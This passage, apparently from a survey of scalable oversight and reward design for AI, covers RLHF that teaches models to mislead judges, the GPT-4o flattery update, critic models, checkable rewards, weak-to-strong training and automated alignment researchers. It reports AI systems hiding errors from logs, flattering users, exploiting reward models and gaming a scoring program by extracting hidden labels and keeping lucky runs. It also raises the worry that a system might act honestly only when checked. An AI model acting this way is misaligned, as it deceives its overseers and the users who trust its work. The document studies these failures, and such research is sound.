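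A likely reason is that a trigger switched the sleeper agent between two modes of behaviour, and the probe could detect the difference. Wen and colleagues' training created no such switch. It rewarded whatever evaluators approved, and a model that can't detect the errors in its own program may have no internal activity that distinguishes wrong programs from right ones. A method that detects deliberate deception can therefore miss answers that are unintentionally misleading.

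### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but in training the software gave the model only the first 482. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story.

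Under these conditions, the system couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the system chose the same option, whether A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, replaced the language model with a newer one and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

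Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second argument has some force, but the judges in their experiment did have the story for three minutes, and the judges' lack of time doesn't explain why the system itself couldn't read it.

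The story results therefore show what happens when the reward contains almost no information about the truth, which is a more extreme case than ordinary human error. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Their criticism is also weaker for the programs. The software shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming result remains the better evidence that training on an ordinary judge's shortcuts can make wrong answers more convincing.

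### A judge who reads only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a mathematical study of a judge who reasons sensibly but sees only part of what a system did. In one example, a system installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The judge sees only a log of messages. The system can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that discards error messages.

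Suppose that stopping after the drivers is worth 0 and a failure that appears in the log is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −10, because the user can't fix a problem they don't know about. If the log ends after the drivers without an error, the system may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. A judge who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20% values this log at

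0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.

That is better than −5, so the judge prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, and training favours hiding errors.

A more suspicious judge, who believes there is a 60% chance of a hidden failure, gives the same log −6, so hiding errors no longer improves the system's score. But a system that really did stop after installing the drivers also gets −6. When CUDA is unlikely to install, stopping is the best choice, yet the system gets a higher score by trying to install it anyway and recording the failure.

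Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification when it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. They proved that if the behaviour that scores best with a judge who sees only a log of the work isn't actually the best, it must involve at least one of these. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, but not that the system intends anything.

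Ordinary RLHF uses the judge's opinion of the log as if it were an opinion of what the system did. A developer could instead work out what the judge believed had happened, and infer from that how much the judge values each outcome. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a system installs the programming language Python and may then install an add-on called NumPy. The log records only errors in the second step, so a log that ends after Python could mean that NumPy installed without errors or that the system stopped without trying. Suppose the judge considers these equally likely, and the judge's choices imply a value of 3 for the log. If stopping is worth 1, then installing NumPy without errors must be worth 5, since the average of 1 and 5 is 3. The developer can infer the value of stopping from comparisons involving other logs.

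This repair doesn't work for the CUDA installation, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the system would have hidden an error. Suppose the judge considers both versions of the system equally likely and values the log at 10. Each version could be worth 10, or the version that hides errors could be worth 20 and the other 0. No number of comparisons can show which pair of values is correct, and a developer who inferred the second pair would reward hiding errors.

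The repair is guaranteed only if the developer knows what the judge saw and what the judge believed on seeing it, and if the choices leave no ambiguity of this kind. Under these conditions, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the reward. The conditions are plausible for a short installation log with a few possible histories. For a research report, nobody could list everything that might have gone wrong out of the judge's sight, let alone how likely the judge thought each possibility was.

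### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several reward signals already used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

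Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reactions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial with users couldn't have exposed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. The testers who noticed something were instead comparing the model with a written standard of good behaviour and with their own taste. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements, so we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

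### Does the system have to be smarter than the judge?

The harm can begin before a system reaches superhuman ability. In Wen and colleagues' study, the model that answered questions about stories was right about half the time before this training, on questions with two options, and ordinary readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. GPT-4o had more general knowledge than most of its users, but many of them were asking about their own lives, which they knew far more about than it did.

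Training can do harm whenever something other than quality wins approval and is easier for the system to provide. This can happen when judges are rushed, lack evidence or enjoy praise, so haste alone isn't a sufficient explanation. ChatGPT's users could take as long as they liked before giving a thumbs-up, and the judge in Lang and colleagues' example would learn nothing more by studying the log for a week. Wen and colleagues used only one time limit for each task, so we can't tell from their data how many errors more time would have prevented.

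Imperfect judges don't always have this effect. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the reward model was trained on ordinary users' flawed preferences, but training against it still made answers much more accurate. Once the story was available, answering correctly was apparently an easier way to earn reward than inventing evidence.

A more capable system does not necessarily exploit a given reward model faster. Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. But they tried only these two sizes, and thought neither model was capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model.

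The harm is harder to discover and repair in a superhuman system. Wen and colleagues could detect it because they had the correct answers, and a developer with a weak system can still give judges the full text, an extra hour or an expert to consult. These measures are not enough when no available expert can tell whether the answer is right.

### Help from a critic

A second model can help a judge find flaws that the judge has no time to look for. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write criticisms of summaries. These criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had added deliberately to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, and on most tasks they were also better at criticising their own work, even though that work was harder to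 fault. But the measurements suggested that even large models may be able to recognise flaws that they don't describe, so a judge can't assume that a summary is sound because the model reports no flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did similar work on computer programs. They inserted bugs and measured how often reviewers found them. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained for the task, caught many more of these bugs than human contractors did. The contractors also preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human-written ones, but the number of inserted bugs caught is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

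The contractors took their time, spending a median of 50 minutes per task. They were typical of the people OpenAI hired to judge ChatGPT's answers, though not the best reviewers it could have found. They had considerable experience with Python, but some clearly lacked knowledge of the subject the program dealt with. Giving such judges more time would probably have helped less than giving them a critic.

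Critics can also report flaws that don't exist, and this matters most when real flaws are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 8 of them but also flags 18 (20%) of the 90 sound programs. A judge who believes all 26 warnings will reject 18 good programs to stop 8 bad ones. Checking the warnings means examining 26 specific claims instead of 100 whole programs, which saves work if the claims are easy to check. In the debate experiments of 2026, however, some weaker judges checked less for themselves once they had a critic.

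A critic trained for approval could also learn to describe imaginary bugs convincingly, for the same reason that Wen and colleagues' models learned to defend wrong answers. Inserting bugs deliberately offers some protection, because the experimenter knows where they are. But a bug a person inserts may be easier to find than an error that remains after training against the judge's own tests. Wen and colleagues pointed out that most research on helping judges had not used subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues had tested their critics on them.

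## Training beyond the judge: checkable rewards and generalisation, 2017 to 2026

Researchers use critics and debates to improve a judge's verdicts, but some AI systems have surpassed their teachers without this help. They learned either from a reward that needs no judge, such as the result of a game, or from imperfect labels that they came to exceed in accuracy. The 2019 argument applies to open-ended tasks, so it is consistent with the success of rewards that need no judge, though it matters less if few open-ended tasks remain. A system that reliably learned more than its judge knows would challenge the argument more directly.

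### Learning from the result of a game

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. At each turn, it searched through possible continuations before choosing a move. Training then adjusted its neural network to predict the moves the search had selected and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

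Few language-model tasks have a result as clear as a win at Go. Karpathy wrote in August 2024, in the remark that Willison reproduced, that nobody had convincingly used real reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. Mathematics and programming are easier to reward, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much reinforcement learning could improve a language model at both.

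### Five million answers that nobody marked

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek began with a model that had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions because it suspected that they would hold the model back. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model receives a problem in mathematics, programming or logic and writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
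2. A program compares the final result with the known solution, or runs the submitted code on test cases. It rewards correct answers, and also rewards the model for setting out its reasoning in the required format.
3. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of the push depends on how unusual a reward is for that problem:

push = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

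Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets one of −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes.

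DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in total, and no person marked any of them. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, though nobody had shown it how.

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an improvement over RLHF that needs no human feedback, which is true only where a program can check the answers. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese, and the model performed less well at writing. To make a more useful assistant, called R1, DeepSeek went back to reward models for general requests. It trained one of them on 66,000 comparisons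 judged by another language model. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the system to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### How checks go wrong

A checking program applies the same rule to every answer, however persuasive, but the rule may measure the wrong thing. DeepSeek's program checked only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right one earned the full reward. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess would earn it a quarter of the time. Tests of code have similar loopholes. If a sorting program is tested on three lists, it can pass by storing the sorted versions of those three.

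Checks can also reject correct work. For example, a test might fail a sound program for not using the exact wording of an error message that the instructions never mentioned. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. But training on tests with these flaws teaches a system to guess the tester's unstated expectations.

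Both kinds of fault are easier to repair than a bias in human judges. Once someone notices the fault, a developer can correct the test and rerun it on every earlier answer, whereas people would have to judge the answers again to replace biased verdicts.

### What a proof checker can establish

By late 2026, the best models had nearly solved the hardest short-answer mathematics tests. In September, the research organisation Epoch AI declared Tier 4 of its FrontierMath problems saturated, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

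Research mathematicians usually want a proof, which has no final number for a program to check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five of the ten attempts were likely correct after expert feedback, but OpenAI had also been confident about one that experts judged incorrect.

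In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the models together solved "maybe eight" of the first-round problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Some answers cited a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is. Others had a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, where a reader could easily miss it. More reading time would help experts catch such mistakes, but few have time to check thousands of pages.

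A proof checker can take over most of this reading. Lean is a language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what it should. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If the formal statement requires only p or p + 2 to be prime, instead of both, Lean will accept a proof that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid had already proved. But checking that one statement has its intended meaning is much less work than following a 200-page proof.

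On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. OpenAI said some of the others could contain errors.

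OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A mistaken sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Reports differ on who found the mistaken sign. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

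The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, because mathematicians had hardly begun to check them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he was worried about the results without a Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve. Without a checker, someone has to pick out the successes from a larger number of failures, some of which look just as convincing.

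A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result matters or is new. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, of which only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In August, OpenAI had published ten results on long-standing problems, with Lean proofs, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

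Proof checkers nevertheless weaken the 2019 argument by showing that open-ended tasks can become checkable. Judging a long proof used to require an expert's opinion, but for some proofs it now requires a computer and a reader who understands the statement. Nothing comparable exists for economic policy or for deciding whether to have eye surgery, because people can't write down in advance what a correct answer must satisfy.

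### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

A developer might hope that training on checkable problems also improves work that nobody can check. DeepSeek's tests of R1 at several stages give some idea of how far this happens. The table shows R1's scores before and after training on reasoning problems, and at the end of further training that included general writing and preference rewards.

| Test | How it is scored | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training | Final model |
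|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Correct number | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | Answer key | 74.1% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | A language model's preference | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (difficult general requests) | A language model's preference | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

Reasoning training clearly improved scores on tests with right answers. It had little effect on the two tests in which a model compares replies, where most of the improvement came later, when DeepSeek trained on general examples and preferences. This is evidence that reasoning training doesn't automatically bring large gains elsewhere, but it comes from one model in early 2025. The preference tests also measure approval, so they could miss an improvement in the substance of the replies. And DeepSeek had collected preferences with the same prompt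 format that ArenaHard uses, so some of the final gain may come from training that resembled the test.

The manuscripts of October 2026 offer more recent, though anecdotal, evidence on whether skill at proving theorems brings skill at explaining them. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When she asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the paper can't tell whether its author or its critic is mistaken. Other mathematicians were less negative about the writing. Hector Pasten, for example, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

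A member of the OpenAI team that trained a model for the mathematical olympiad acknowledged the difficulty. He or she told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with artificial general intelligence "won't be easy to judge as correct or not" and would be more loosely specified than olympiad problems. Measuring transfer better would require open-ended tasks whose quality someone had already established, and developers lack these.

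### A strong student with a weak teacher

A system may also outgrow its teacher without any checker. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one. Their experiment had three parts:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, with many mistakes.
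2. They trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do the task. They called this the ceiling.

As in the sandwiching experiments, the result is reported as the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the teacher's score and the best attainable score, or ceiling, that the student closes. A student that only copied the teacher would close none of it. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half the gap.

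A student model can outperform its teacher because it doesn't have to learn the task from the teacher's labels. A large model has been trained on so much text that it may already be able to tell a happy customer from an angry one, so the labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction to make. Random errors in the labels then do little damage, because no simple rule would reproduce them.

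Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-option language questions | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap |
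| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when the models were closer in ability | Using intermediate models as successive teachers |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the replies without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last task matters most for RLHF because it is what a reward model does. In the example above, recovering 10% of the gap would take accuracy from 60% to 63%. Intermediate teachers, which helped in chess, made no difference on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman systems unless researchers find better methods.

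Even a much better result on this task would leave two problems. The "correct" labels were people's preferences, so a perfect model would predict what people like rather than recognise what is true. Burns and colleagues also measured the reward model's accuracy but didn't train an assistant against it. A reward model that is usually right can still fail in that training, because the assistant can learn to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

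### Learning the teacher's mistakes

The main danger is that a student learns to predict the teacher's label instead of the right answer. Suppose the teacher is a small model that labels every review containing the word "great" as favourable, including one that calls a film a great waste of time. The student could learn to recognise whether the reviewer liked the film or to predict the teacher's label. Both rules fit most of the labels, but only predicting the teacher fits all of them, so longer training increasingly favours it.

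Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 points on this task and 15 on the language questions. But finding that moment requires correct answers, which a developer with a superhuman system wouldn't have.

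The confidence method rewards the student for firm answers, even where they contradict the teacher. It made students copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But it assumes that the student's own answers are better than the teacher's, and it would make a confidently wrong student more confident in its errors.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. A language model has seen few descriptions of how a much smaller model goes wrong, but it was trained to predict billions of human sentences, so it has had extensive practice at predicting what people believe and say. If judges tend to trust a confident tone or a familiar argument, a capable system will probably detect the pattern quickly.

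The experiment's results may be too optimistic for another reason. The large models had probably been trained on human answers to similar questions, so the labels could bring out knowledge already in their training text, but nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to learn from. Burns and colleagues tried to address this with image models. They used AlexNet, an old network, to label pictures for a stronger one that had been trained without labels. The stronger network still surpassed AlexNet by a wide margin, but on a task that people can do easily.

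A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reached similar conclusions about the teacher. It proved limits on the student's errors and found that a good result requires a fairly accurate teacher whose confidence matches its accuracy. It also advised against training the student for too long. Under certain assumptions about tasks with numerical answers, it proved that the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer who can't check the answers will struggle to tell whether those assumptions hold.

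These results suggest that one step of the 2019 argument is too strong. Training on a weak judge's verdicts can produce a system better than the judge if the verdicts are right often enough to show what the judge is looking for and the mistakes are hard to predict. The small teachers met the first condition because they had trained on correct answers. A judge of open-ended work has had no such training, and a judge who can't tell a good answer from a plausible bad one doesn't meet that condition.

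### Agents that searched for better methods

In 2026, AI systems began to work on this problem themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to improve weak-to-strong training. Each copy could propose a method, run the experiment and read the others' findings. A separate program compared the resulting predictions with hidden correct labels and returned the performance gap recovered.

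The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap at best. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. Both models were small, with roughly 0.5 billion parameters in the teacher and 4 billion in the student, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 10% that Burns and colleagues reported.

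The methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one also helped on mathematics and programming. Another helped only on mathematics, because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were worse for programs. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out the large model's knowledge well enough and that richer ways of questioning it might work better.

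The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many runs, and used the scoring program to work out some of the hidden labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed the loopholes, the agents found new ones. Because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, the figure of 97% probably overstates how good their methods were, and the tests on new data are more informative.

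In August 2026, Anthropic published a broader study of automated researchers, in which Claude looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Public tests measured each kind, and the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen during its search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

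On deception, Claude closed 85% of the distance on average, compared with 20% for the proposals of six experienced researchers. These averages overstate Claude's advantage. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Its best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Claude also mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of its proposals on flattery used the same one.

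Part of the study resembles the situation that worried Ought and Christiano. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, tried to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The weaker model could do this because tests showed which of its attempts had worked, so it wasn't relying on its own opinion of the stronger model's answers.

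Anthropic used another model to read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them. Anthropic thought this caught most of the cheating, since the agents still tended to mention such attempts in their written reasoning, but it cautioned that future models might not. Some kinds of bad behaviour are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements would survive long further training.

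### Beginning with research that can be tested

Both studies had a score to improve, but much alignment research has none. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore wants to automate testable research first and use it to help with the rest. He considers research testable if it only has to improve a number or if, as in ordinary science, further experiments can correct a researcher's judgement. He calls the rest conceptual research, where people can do little except think and argue.

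Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on debate and other oversight procedures, including ones no person has thought of. They could also improve methods for reading what happens inside a model, and study when good behaviour on checked work carries over to unchecked work. People would then have better tools for evaluating conceptual research. His immediate goal is to have AI systems that do alignment research about as well as the best human experts, which is more modest than supervising a superhuman system. Those systems could then help with more capable ones.

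The history of oversight research gives the proposal some support. Carlsmith classes the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as conceptual research because nobody could properly test their ideas at the time. Better language models later made many of those ideas testable. Researchers may therefore have to rely on a judge's opinion of a good idea for only a few years, until they can test it.

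The weak point is the step from testable research to research that is hard to test. To learn whether an oversight procedure works on philosophical questions, a researcher needs to know some of the right answers, which Carlsmith acknowledges are harder to obtain for such questions. Researchers can test procedures on questions with known answers and hope the lessons carry over, but the measurements so far are not reassuring. DeepSeek's reasoning training did little to improve responses to general requests, and a method that had done well on small models brought no clear gain on a large one.

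Carlsmith also warns that a system pursuing its own aims could do honest work wherever it expected someone to check. Experiments on checkable questions would then make it look more trustworthy than it is.

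## Paid expert judgement on open-ended tasks, 2023 to 2026

Developers have no test for whether a model gives good medical advice or plans research well, so the reward has to come from someone's judgement. AI companies now buy much of this judgement from doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists, who are better judges than ordinary contractors because they know far more about their subjects. But a company that can't assess medical advice will also struggle to check a doctor's grading of it.

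### What companies buy

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, asks a model questions as a patient or doctor might and intervenes when a reply seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers. The specialists grade replies with a rubric, a list of criteria they write after consulting others in their field. Gold cites an estimate that this kind of work is worth at least $17 billion.

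Mercor pays an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, while the average for all AI trainers is $31. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were offering some lawyers $400 an hour.

A specialist's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, however long the specialist thought about it. A written critique conveys more because it also explains what is wrong. A rubric takes longer to write, but a developer can reuse it for every answer the model gives to the same question.

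Specialists don't always know more than the model. Chiao told Gold that it sometimes gives answers she wouldn't have thought of. Dagens PS describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, only for ChatGPT to answer them in half an hour. Mathematicians can check such an answer, but a specialist who gets an unfamiliar answer to an open-ended question has to judge whether it is an insight or a mistake.

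### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, show how a rubric can replace a test in reinforcement learning. Each question has its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, and each criterion has a weight. A language model reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. In the simplest version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

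Suppose a parent asks what to do about a small child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria. The criteria are invented, but the weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues used.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that need urgent care (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin, which can harm children (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Advises giving fluids (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
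| Explains that fever is usually harmless (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 ≈ 0.66 | 2.0 / 2.9 ≈ 0.69 |

Answer B gives dangerous advice but earns the higher reward, because its other merits outweigh the mistake. A larger weight for the pitfall would fix this example, but someone would have to foresee the problem. In a second version, the language model sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version got better results overall, though it is harder to tell why an answer received its score.

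Rubrics, like factored evaluation, replace a hard question about quality with several easier ones. A judge doesn't need medical training to check whether an answer mentions aspirin. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics improved the judgements of every language model they tested, and that the smallest models improved most.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions in several ways and scored it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by doctors.

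| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward is a judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Reward is a judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by doctors did no better than rubrics written by a model that was given a good answer. A specialist may therefore only need to write or approve one answer, which a model can turn into criteria. Rubrics written without reference answers beat a simple comparison with a reference answer by only 0.3 points.

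These scores may overstate the method's benefits, because the language model that supplied the rewards during training also graded the final answers. A model that had learned to satisfy this grader would score well even if doctors saw no improvement. In a separate experiment, training with science rubrics also raised scores on GPQA Diamond. The gain was smaller, up to 7% in relative terms over training on a judge's overall score, but it is less open to this objection because GPQA Diamond has an answer key.

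Rubrics can also supplement a test. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final number is right, which DeepSeek's checking program could not do. But a rubric gives credit only for what its writer thought of. If a model proposes a better treatment than the doctor who wrote the rubric had in mind, its answer may meet fewer criteria than a conventional one, and training will discourage it.

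### When specialists disagree

Like a patient in a market for credence goods, the developer cannot easily judge the quality of the doctor's work. The developer can ask a second specialist to check the grades, but specialists often disagree about open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

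These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5% of papers (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The real committees disagreed only a third less often than that. Conferences often assign papers to reviewers who aren't experts on the topic, so carefully chosen specialists might agree more often.

Agreement is much higher when graders apply a written standard. In *Text2World* (2025), two inspectors checked whether examples in a formal planning language met set requirements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.82, compared with about 0.33 for the conference committees.

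A developer can try to raise agreement among specialists by writing better instructions. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, recommends having a language model draft the guidelines, a person revise them, and a model look for remaining weaknesses. This takes less of the specialists' time than collecting more grades. But instructions can make specialists agree on the wrong thing. Doctors instructed to prefer whichever answer sends the patient to a clinic will give more similar grades, whether or not the patients needed to go.

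### Graders who ask a model

A paid specialist may also hand the work to a language model. The best measurements of this practice come from ordinary online workers. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of these abstracts, and estimated that workers had used a language model to produce 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Keystroke records supported the estimate. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the program classed all five as human.

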